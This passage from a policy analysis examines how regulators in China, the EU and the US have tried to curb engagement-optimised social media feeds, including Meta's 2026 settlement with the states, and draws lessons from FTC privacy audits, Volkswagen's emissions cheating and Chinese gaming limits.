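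A campaign of under three months is far quicker than an EU case, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to obey a government that can suspend their services. But companies also know when a campaign is due to end. If a company restrains its ranking from November to February and loosens it in March, officials who return two years later will find the same problem. The second campaign focused on addiction more than two years after the ban took effect, which suggests that officials thought the problem had survived. This is weak evidence, because Chinese regulators routinely repeat campaigns on many subjects.

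There is firmer evidence that the ban did not end engagement ranking. The Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied was still ranking videos by predicted engagement in May 2022, two months after the ban took effect. In 2025 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, explained that a video's priority in its ranking depends on the predicted probability of each user action multiplied by the value of that action. X uses the same basic formula.

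Neither example proves a breach, since the ban covers only models that lead users to addiction, not every model that predicts engagement. Companies may also have lowered some weights in response to the campaigns. The rule has been in force for more than four years, but Chinese regulators have not published a series of measurements starting before 2022, which outsiders would need to know whether feeds became less compulsive.

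### Pressure on the EU's rules

The EU's rules face more open political opposition. US officials have attacked the Digital Services Act as censorship and as a burden on American companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. A week later, and less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had welcomed the TikTok Lite commitments.

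The Commission nevertheless issued all three sets of findings on addictive design and rabbit holes in the following year. On 3 December 2026 it added findings against Meta over scam adverts, in a case opened in April 2024 (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). US pressure has not stopped the cases, but it could still affect the size of a fine or the date of a decision. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, because the Commission does not publish the records behind its investigations. The full decision against X gives a rare view of how the Commission builds a case, but it became public only when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, which opposes the Act, released it (Fabbri, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026).

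The European Commission has been trying to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its main proposal, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, dealt mostly with data protection, cookies and AI and did not change the duties on ranking. At the same time, the Commission began a "fitness check" of the EU's wider digital rulebook, which could later lead to changes in the Act.

Some governments are also losing interest in design rules. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), written from the perspective of an Amnesty International campaigner, reports that most EU member states have turned towards banning young teenagers from social media. Such a ban would protect the children it kept out but leave the feed unchanged for older teenagers and adults. It would also give politicians a visible achievement, which could weaken support for slower work on ranking rules.

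In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

A platform could comply with a rule against relying "solely" on engagement without changing its ranking. In the earlier example of a provocative opinion and a tax explainer, raising the weight of the survey answer from zero to 0.01 would mean the platform no longer relied solely on engagement, but the opinion would still rank first, by 0.302 to 0.116. Legislators could close this gap by setting a minimum weight or, better, by requiring that stated preferences change what children see.

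The planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law, may require companies to offer effective controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Isola still described it as forthcoming in November 2026. Such controls have the same weakness as Article 38, since few people use them. Turning the features off by default, as the Commission has asked Meta to do, would reach far more users.

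### The case for negotiating slowly

Critics have good reasons to object to the pace. Dittmer argues that the Act relies on platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. The scam-advert case supports this. Meta described the risk in each of its first four annual risk assessments, but the Commission found that it had remained largely unchanged throughout. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

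Acting quickly is legally risky, however. Verfassungsblog argues that the case against Meta is legally weak, because a public authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule that is clear enough to follow. The Act's articles on systemic risk don't mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement optimisation. The Commission could have held a public consultation and then issued guidelines on reducing these risks, as it did for the protection of minors, but it went straight to individual cases.

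This objection is stronger against some demands than others. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems as a possible way to reduce risk, so no large platform can be surprised that the Commission cares about ranking. The 2025 guidelines on minors also advise platforms to give children's explicit signals priority over their behaviour. A demand to stop using viewing time in every adult's feed has much less support in any published text. If the EU's courts annulled a decision on that point, every other platform would benefit.

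Negotiation avoids this danger and could produce a more precise rule than a judge or legislator would write. TikTok knows which of its signals depend on viewing time. A binding commitment could list them, specify a baseline feed for measuring changes and require the company to keep its test results. The Commission would then have to prove only that TikTok had breached the commitment, as with TikTok Lite.

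Slow preparation can also help with later cases. Officials spent two and a half years building their testing tools and say they are looking beyond TikTok. In July 2026 the Commission was separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, so it could reuse much of that work.

Yet the company gains from delay, because it keeps its revenue during the talks and can bargain over every definition. Meta's staff recognised this advantage when they planned to verify advertisers voluntarily. The public would see little of the bargaining, and according to Verfassungsblog, the Commission will probably present even a modest redesign as a victory. Isola also doubted in February that TikTok could easily satisfy the Commission, because the Commission had already judged TikTok's existing time limits inadequate.

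A deal would be worth waiting for if outsiders could check that the company was complying with it. Bits of Freedom could enforce a right to a lasting choice because it needed only a phone to show that Meta had not respected it. If TikTok settles by promising to rely more on stated preferences, users will need published measurements to know whether it has kept that promise.

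## US courts: the limits of orders and the 2026 Meta settlement

In August 2026 Meta gave most US states the kind of binding commitments that the European Commission might one day get from TikTok. But American officials face an obstacle that European ones largely don't, because the First Amendment restricts government interference with speech and platforms argue that ranking posts is speech. If the courts agree, a state will need a very strong justification for telling a company how to order its feed.

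### Is ranking protected speech?

The leading precedent is Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as protected expression when the platform is applying its own content standards. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered too few of the laws' possible applications. Kagan left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and ignore content standards.

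Engagement ranking comes close to that description, but the big platforms' feeds don't fit it exactly. Facebook, for example, leaves out posts that break its rules before it predicts how users will respond to the rest. A company can therefore compare its feed to a newspaper's front page, on which editors arrange other people's writing. On this view, the company uses the weights in its formula to express a judgement about what is worth seeing, and a law that changes those weights also denies readers the selection they came for.

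The opposing view is that ranking software only estimates what each person will tap, whereas an editor conveys something by putting one article above another. It is hard to say what the company's message is if the same formula gives two users entirely different feeds. West, Novelli and colleagues discuss a middle position that treats recommendations as commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech.

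California's SB 976, the ban on "addictive feeds" for minors, has become the main test. NetChoice, a trade association that includes Google, Meta and X, asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to block the feed rules, and the court refused in September 2025. Nelson (2025), writing for the panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, explained that the association could not argue its members' individual cases for them because a court would need to know how each company's algorithm worked. A company that wants constitutional protection for its ranking therefore has to show a judge what the ranking does.

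In the same ruling, the outcome depended on the type of rule. The judges accepted a requirement that minors' accounts be private by default. They applied intermediate scrutiny (JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*, 2025), which a law passes if it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. But they blocked a requirement to hide like counts because they considered it a restriction on content and thought California had less restrictive options (Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*).

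Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own suits in November 2025, arguing that the feed rules burden both their speech and their users' (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Davila, the federal judge in the case, refused to suspend the rules on 5 August 2026. The judge found that the companies had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment" (MLex, 2026, *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law*). Davila saw them as "merely relying on predictive modelling" (Swift, 2026, *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*) to produce feeds that mirrored the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

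Later that month Davila also declined to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, finding that compliance would not cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). California can therefore enforce the rules while the Ninth Circuit considers the appeal. These are preliminary rulings about who is likely to win, so the companies could still win the case.

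If Davila's reasoning stands, the companies that rank most purely by predicted behaviour will have the weakest claim to protection. A feed built on "worth my time" answers might be no better protected, since it also relies on predicting a user's response. But a feed that promotes compassion or careful reasoning, like two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, reflects a view about what is good. A state order requiring platforms to adopt such a ranking would probably face the strictest constitutional test. US laws that restrict the use of personal data are therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than laws that specify what a feed should promote.

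Under this reasoning, a company might also avoid the law by giving a small ranking boost to posts it considers civil and arguing that its feed now carries a message. A court would then have to decide how much editorial judgement a mostly predictive formula must include for the First Amendment to protect it.

New York has a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024. It bans addictive feeds for under-18s without parental consent, starting 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025. New York is in a different federal circuit, so judges there don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Conflicting rulings would make the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question Kagan left open.

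### New Mexico finds harm but leaves the algorithm alone

A state judge in New Mexico took a more cautious view of the First Amendment the day after Davila's order. New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026, after a trial over what Meta had told young users about the risks of its platforms, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

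After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's experts had testified that studies had not shown that social media harms teenagers' mental health, but Biedscheid found the state's experts more convincing. On 6 August 2026, in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had wanted a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid shortened it to five years and reduced the sum because other platforms had contributed to the harm.

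The verdict and the fund add up to $942 million, or about 0.5% of Meta's 2025 turnover. If teenagers bring in 2% of the company's revenue, as Lyons estimated, the total is nearly a quarter of what Meta earns from teenagers worldwide in a year. But neither payment depends on how Meta ranks posts in future, so they deter drift only by showing what another lawsuit might cost.

Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could instead ask users more often what they value, give more weight to safety and well-being, or measure value over longer periods than its usual short experiments cover. But Biedscheid ordered no changes to the design of the algorithms, autoplay or infinite scroll.

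Biedscheid refused mainly because the state's requests about the algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also used an analogy proposed by Meta, in which a court can order a factory to stop polluting but can't take over its production. Redesigning the algorithms would be like putting the factory into receivership. The changes would also probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

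Meta was the only platform in the case, but its rivals also use autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid also thought that restricting these features at Meta alone could threaten the company's viability, and that rules for a whole industry should come from legislators or the executive. He predicted that strict age checks at one company would send users to others. In the 2020 election experiment, Instagram users whom Meta moved to a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok, which gives this worry some support.

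Section 230 thus limited the remedy without preventing liability. Biedscheid had allowed the nuisance claim because it concerned Meta's design rather than its users' posts, but he then treated changes to that design as a threat to how Meta presents those posts. Other courts may decide differently. Davila had just found that similar feeds were probably not protected speech, though SB 976 restricts the use of personal data and does not require a judge to supervise a redesign.

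Of these objections, vagueness is the one future plaintiffs can do most about, because Biedscheid was willing to give precise orders about what Meta's systems do. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. It must also measure how well it detects new images of child sexual abuse and improve that rate by at least 5% within five years. A tester can check whether Meta obeys the ban, and the detection target has a baseline and a deadline. An order to rank less by engagement would need a similar test or target. The baseline can still be a weak point, because Meta takes the first measurement itself and a low figure would make the target easier to reach.

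Biedscheid also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or an average of three hours a day. Internal data showed that the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site. That is 145 hours over 30 days, so the limit would cut their use by at least 38%. Most teenagers would never reach the limit. Because it is monthly, a teenager could still spend nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days.

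The order relies heavily on warnings instead of changing the feed. Meta must show minors a banner linking to safety information at least once a week. It must also show new users under 18 an information screen every day for their first 30 days, covering topics that include "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm. Meta must hide like counts from minors by default and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours.

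The order's safeguards against backsliding are stronger than its limits on design. For five years, Meta may not weaken the required minimum protections for minors unless the state agrees in writing or the court permits it. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. Meta must also file a compliance report with the court every six months. University review boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers qualify to use the company's research tools.

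The state had also asked for an independent monitor. Biedscheid refused because the monitor would have chosen both what to measure and what level was acceptable. The state can review Meta's compliance itself or delegate the work to another body. The judge may appoint a monitor later if disputes over some requirement become frequent. For now, the court depends on Meta's own reports unless the state finds another source of evidence.

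### What Meta agreed with the states

Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, took Meta to trial in Oakland that same month. Meta had settled an earlier case, brought by a Kentucky school district, shortly before its June trial date, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). Meta settled the Oakland case in the trial's second week. Fifty-two attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia joined the deal (Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed.

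The guaranteed sum is about 6% of Meta's 2025 turnover, the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The states secured it 34 months after suing, no faster than the European Commission has moved. But they also got binding changes to the product, which the Commission's cases on addictive design had not yet produced.

The deal is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. A judge reviews whether such a settlement is fair, reasonable and lawful, but doesn't have to decide whether its terms will protect anyone. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the parties stressed that experienced lawyers had negotiated for more than two years with help from technical experts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's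 approval* (2026). It took effect the next day, and all its deadlines run from then (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

Teenagers generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta (2026) says teenagers can't turn off the daily limits. Within a year, the company must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy. The time limits depend on this, because they wouldn't apply to a 15-year-old whom Meta mistook for an adult.

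The limits change Meta's incentives only for teenagers who would otherwise reach two hours a day. A more gripping feed can't keep them on any longer that day, but engagement ranking could still add as much as 80 minutes for a teenager who normally spends 40. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, too, a time limit removes the incentive to make a service addictive only if it is low enough to constrain the user.

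The settlement lets teenagers choose a chronological feed that doesn't use their profile. They can also disable autoplay, and parents can make either choice the default, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported California in the SB 976 cases. As under Article 38 of the EU's Act, the ranked feed stays on unless someone changes the setting. Parental control could lead more teenagers to use the chronological feed, but only in families where a parent finds and uses the setting.

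| Term | New Mexico order | Settlement with most states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day |
| Default ranking | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a chronological option |
| Outside check | None for now | Independent auditor for five years |
| Reporting | Meta files reports with the court | Auditor reports to the states, apparently in confidence |
| Changes to the terms | Weakening needs the state's consent or a court order | Can change when a rival or another state agrees different terms |

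Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and messages, as needed to assess how Meta is carrying out the terms. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

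These conditions are better than those under the Digital Services Act. Meta can't choose the auditor alone, and it could not refuse to act on a material weakness, as X refused to do after its critical audit. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* says the auditor and the states will check whether the changes work, and not only whether they exist. But the auditor assesses the agreed terms. If Meta retrained the survey model behind its default feed on watch time, the auditor might see the change in the data but be unable to call it a breach.

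The public may learn little from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit focused on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for Meta to hand over sensitive data, but outsiders must rely on the states to notice problems and act on them. The audits last for only five years, so teenagers who come later will have no guarantee of an outside check.

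The settlement is a court order, so the states can ask the judge to enforce it, and Meta risks being held in contempt if it disobeys. In Amsterdam, Bits of Freedom sued to make Meta respect users' choice of feed. A parent or campaign group could not bring such a case under the settlement, because US courts generally let only the parties enforce a consent judgment. Meta can ask the court to modify the order if the facts or the law change significantly, for example if the Supreme Court gives ranking strong protection.

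An equal-treatment clause could tighten or loosen the settlement's terms. If Meta accepts stricter terms with any one state, all the others get them within 30 days. This could tighten the rules over time, but it also gives Meta a reason to resist every new demand. If one state won a concession that cost Meta $10 million per jurisdiction, the clause would raise the total to $520 million across all 52. If a state settles comparable claims with another platform on terms more favourable to that platform, it must offer Meta the same treatment. A lenient deal with TikTok could therefore weaken Meta's obligations in that state.

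### A floor, or a change in the product?

Defenders point to the scale of the deal, and Oregon's announcement calls the changes more comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told Bansal and Hendrix that letting teenagers turn off algorithmic feeds and hiding like counts would help against compulsive use and social comparison. The Ninth Circuit had stopped California from requiring hidden like counts. Settlements can avoid this First Amendment obstacle because a company can agree to a restriction that a state may not be able to impose, but they bind only the companies that choose to sign.

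EPIC objects that most of the terms repeat existing state laws or features that Meta already claims to offer in Teen Accounts, though it sees value in an enforceable minimum. Such a minimum could make the protections much more durable. Meta faced no automatic consequence when many of Instagram's safety tools were judged ineffective or missing in the 2025 test, but removing a tool that the settlement requires would breach a court order.

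Other critics think the settlement regulates the wrong things. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies too much on parents and doesn't address default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford noted that it doesn't cover infinite scroll. Arturo Béjar, who ran the 2025 test and testified in Oakland, wants "effectiveness obligations", under which an independent party would measure the harm young people experience and Meta would have to reduce it. A company could not meet such an obligation just by keeping the required buttons in place, though its engineers would still have a reason to optimise for whatever the survey measured.

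### The price of bringing in rivals

Meta owes about $5 billion of the headline sum only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent" duties for teenagers and comparable payments are made, with about $5.3 billion expected from TikTok and YouTube together. Meta would then also cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night-time block. Its rivals can meet the condition on duties through settlements with the states, state or federal laws that impose equivalent obligations, or verified voluntary compliance.

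The stricter time limit fits the competition game described earlier, in which a platform restrains itself only if it expects its rival to do the same. Meta accepted a two-hour limit unconditionally but would not accept one hour while teenagers could spend the second hour on TikTok. This suggests that fear of losing users explains only part of its resistance, since many of the terms apply whatever its rivals do. Meta was also bargaining during a trial, so the clause shows what it could negotiate, which may differ from what its business could withstand.

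The money is harder to interpret, because Meta pays more if its rivals join. Yet within hours of the settlement, it published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta may think that holding its competitors to those measures is worth more than $5 billion, or it may expect them to refuse, which would leave its payment unchanged.

Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who became a critic, thinks the clause could give Meta leverage over its competitors. It certainly gives the states a reason to pursue them, since each dollar won from those companies would bring in about one more from Meta. If TikTok and YouTube paid $5.3 billion between them, the states would also receive roughly the same sum from Meta.

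An identical time limit could also burden Meta's rivals more than Meta. Teenagers averaged about 107 minutes a day on TikTok by its own figures, while Meta's 2026 milestone for the average Instagram user was 46 minutes. If every user matched these figures, a one-hour limit would cut TikTok's teenage use by 44% and leave Instagram's unchanged. Use varies widely, and the Instagram figure is not specific to teenagers, so this indicates only the direction of the difference. YouTube could lose a lot as well, since a 2024 survey cited in the New Mexico judgment found that 73% of US teenagers used it daily, compared with 50% for Instagram.

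Meta's motives don't determine whether the clause is good policy. Stonelake also thinks it could lead to something close to a national standard, and a common limit would stop platforms from gaining by being the least strict. Clay Calvert, a technology-policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, sees the settlement as a way for Google and TikTok to avoid future state lawsuits. They might reasonably find the terms too demanding, particularly if they expect to win in court.

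Even if all the rivals join, a new app could undo the arrangement. An app counts if it works like the existing platforms, has at least 5 million teenage users and keeps them for at least 30 minutes a day, for four months in a row. Once an unregulated app passes that test, the condition of industry-wide adoption can fail, which would remove the basis for the stricter limits. A teenager could then lose protection on Instagram because of an app they had never used. The test can also work against Meta, because ten small apps with 2 million teenagers each could take a lot of its users' time without any of them counting.

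Neither Google nor TikTok had publicly accepted the terms by early September. In November, Meta, Google and TikTok went to court to challenge a newer California law due to take effect in January 2027 (Lecher 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). The law bans certain features, including personalised feeds, for children under 16. The companies argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

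Meta is fighting a law that would also bind its rivals, less than three months after telling those rivals that it could not protect teenagers alone. The two positions are compatible, because the settlement lets Meta keep a personalised feed as the default and the California law would not. But they suggest that Meta is more willing to accept a limit on teenagers' time than on how it ranks what they see.

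## Older regimes: emissions tests, privacy orders and gaming limits

Rules on what recommender systems optimise are only a few years old, so evidence about longer periods has to come from other fields. A US privacy order has bound Facebook since 2012, governments have tested car exhausts for decades, and China has limited how long minors can play video games. Like companies that run recommender systems, the companies in these cases had a commercial reason to do what the rule discouraged, and they kept control of the product.

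### Twenty years of privacy assessments

The 2026 settlement gives Meta an outside auditor for five years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had already ordered twenty years of outside checks on the same company. Its 2012 order settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Facebook had to get users' consent before sharing their non-public information beyond what their settings allowed. It also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The FTC (2012) told members of the public who had asked for a fine that the law did not allow one for the original conduct, but that a breach of the order could bring civil penalties.

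An FTC official said at the time that auditors would make sure companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, found that the assessments did much less. The order required the programme to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks but did not specify how much privacy users should have. An assessor needed a more specific standard, and the company supplied it. Facebook, like Google under a similar order, chose a type of audit called an attestation, in which managers list assertions about their own controls and the assessor looks for evidence that those controls exist and operate. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that its list had nine assertions, supported by 61 controls.

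Gray points out that this can be circular, because managers assert that their programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on that basis. The seven points in Google's assessments included having a written privacy programme and having staff who worked on it. A security expert cited by Gray contrasts an assessor who checks that a company has a strict password policy with a more demanding auditor who tries to open an account with a weak password. On a platform that ranks by survey answers, the equivalent test would be to compare the survey model's predictions with users' actual answers.

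Assessors have reason to start from the company's account, since its staff know the systems best and an outsider can't examine everything. But this method is poor at finding problems the company has overlooked or failed to disclose, which Gray says are the source of most of the FTC's privacy cases. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* reports that PwC, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook, appeared to concede that companies could in effect set the terms of their own evaluation.

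PwC also worked for Facebook. When the FTC asked in June 2015 how the latest assessment had covered companies that Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, "our client", and expected Facebook to forward it. PwC explained that the assessment excluded businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. The FTC's staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017, so they were reading the reports, but five years into the order they were still asking what PwC had examined.

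PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes the opinion, which PwC based on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users through a quiz app. The scale of this became public in 2018.

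In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaching the 2012 order, including by deceiving users about their control over their data. In a separate statement, a majority of the commissioners said Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its data rules against outside developers (FTC, 2019). Facebook had rules for developers throughout, and an assessor could confirm that they existed. To discover that enforcement depended on money, the assessor would have had to compare how Facebook treated valuable developers with how it treated others. Checking a ranking rule is difficult in the same way, because a platform can have a sound launch policy and waive it whenever following it would greatly reduce watch time.

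The new order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and gave the FTC power to approve the assessor, according to an FTC fact sheet. Protti (2021), writing as a Facebook executive in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, said the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. The new assessor, Protiviti, said it had not relied on managers' assertions and had used principles from the US standards agency NIST, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. It found "substantial" shortfalls, but heavy redactions in its 230-page report keep outsiders from judging how serious they were (MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

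The two assessors' reports are not directly comparable, because Protiviti was applying a stricter order to a programme only six months old. Still, an assessor who uses outside criteria can find failings that a check against the company's own list of controls would miss.

A critical report also has to lead to a remedy, but this one has led mainly to litigation. In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed to tighten the order. It also alleged that Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off developers' access to the data of people who had not used their apps for 90 days, but had left some of that access open until mid-2020. Meta (2024) replied in a heavily redacted 847-page filing that it had more than satisfied the order's requirements.

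Meta went to court within a month of the FTC's proposal. In November 2023 a judge refused to stop the FTC, in May 2025 an appeals court reversed that decision, and in the first half of 2026 both sides filed new briefs, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). Meta argues that the court has exclusive authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The government replies that when Meta signed the settlement, the law already let the FTC modify its own orders and judges review the changes afterwards (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)).

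The D.C. Circuit (2024) recounted that Facebook had waived its right to challenge both the 2012 order and its replacement. Despite those waivers, argument over who can change the terms has gone on for three years. The states' 2026 settlement is less exposed to this dispute because it is a court order.

On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico state judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) calls it the largest penalty to follow the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta expects to appeal. The penalty is five times the federal one and about 12% of Meta's 2025 turnover, but it came more than eight years after the affair became public. Spread over eight years, it amounts to about 1.5% of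 that turnover a year, half of what the invented platform in the earlier example gained from drift.

The order has therefore remained in legal force for 14 years, in its original or replacement form, but compliance failed at least once. Records can show whether a developer still had access to data after the cut-off date, but gradual drift in ranking involves no single event of this kind to look for.

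### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, running it on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised this test from signs such as an unturned steering wheel, the pattern of speeds and the engine's running time. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. About 590,000 vehicles in the United States had the illegal software, according to ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017). Theorists of auditing study how platforms that can identify an auditor could evade audits in the same way.

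Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring cars in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment that samples exhaust while the car is driven. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California and a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The engineers also tested two of the cars on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory to compare each car's results with those from the road.

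The US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, was 0.043 grams per kilometre (Wikimedia Commons' *VW NOx emissions WVU*). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times that limit, or roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, or roughly 0.2 to 0.9 grams, according to West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Hills, traffic or measurement error can't explain a gap this large.

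The ICCT study that exposed Volkswagen's cheating was meant to show European legislators that diesel cars with low emissions were feasible. The ICCT chose the American market because the limits there were strict. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, or 12 cents for each American car with the cheating software. Routine measurement in normal use can therefore reveal cheating that no one suspects, and it need not cost much.

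Getting an admission took longer. According to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the engineers finished testing in May 2013 and submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that December, but it did not fix the problem. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device". By then American regulators had refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Regulators have no such leverage over feeds, because feeds need no approval before users see them.

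The EU began preparing an on-road emissions test before the scandal, and required it for new types of car from September 2017. Carmakers must now meet a limit on public roads, under varied conditions, as well as in the laboratory. At first the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for the portable measuring equipment's margin of error.

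The problem had been widespread in older European cars. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx* examined official tests of diesel cars under controlled conditions. It found suspiciously high emissions in 85% of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of tests on Euro 6 cars that predated the on-road requirement. The ICCT campaigns for cleaner transport, and a suspicious result doesn't prove that a carmaker broke the law. But the ICCT also found emissions at least three or four times the limit in 40 to 75% of tests and vehicle averages, and considers illegal software almost certain in those cases.

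ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* lists 66 models whose manufacturers described settings that, it says, recent EU court rulings should make illegal. In nearly 50 of them, the settings weakened or switched off the emission controls in cold weather. Carmakers defended such settings as protecting the engine, but laboratories test cars at mild temperatures, so the settings also kept the high emissions out of the official results without the car needing to recognise a test.

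A platform could get a flattering audit in the same way. Suppose its software recommends mainstream videos to new accounts because it has little data on them, and starts to exploit a user's weaknesses only after several weeks. Researchers who run new accounts for ten days would record a much milder feed than long-standing users see, even though nobody had programmed the system to deceive them. The equivalent of the road test would be to compare the audit's feeds with those that long-standing users agree to share.

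However, feeds are harder to measure than exhaust. Cars of the same model should perform alike, so testing three was enough to expose a fleet, but every user's feed is different. Nitrogen oxides also have an agreed unit and a legal limit, which repetition in a feed lacks.

### Chinese limits on minors' gaming

Playing time is easy to count, so a legal limit on it can be exact. From November 2019, China required online game companies to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, it cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

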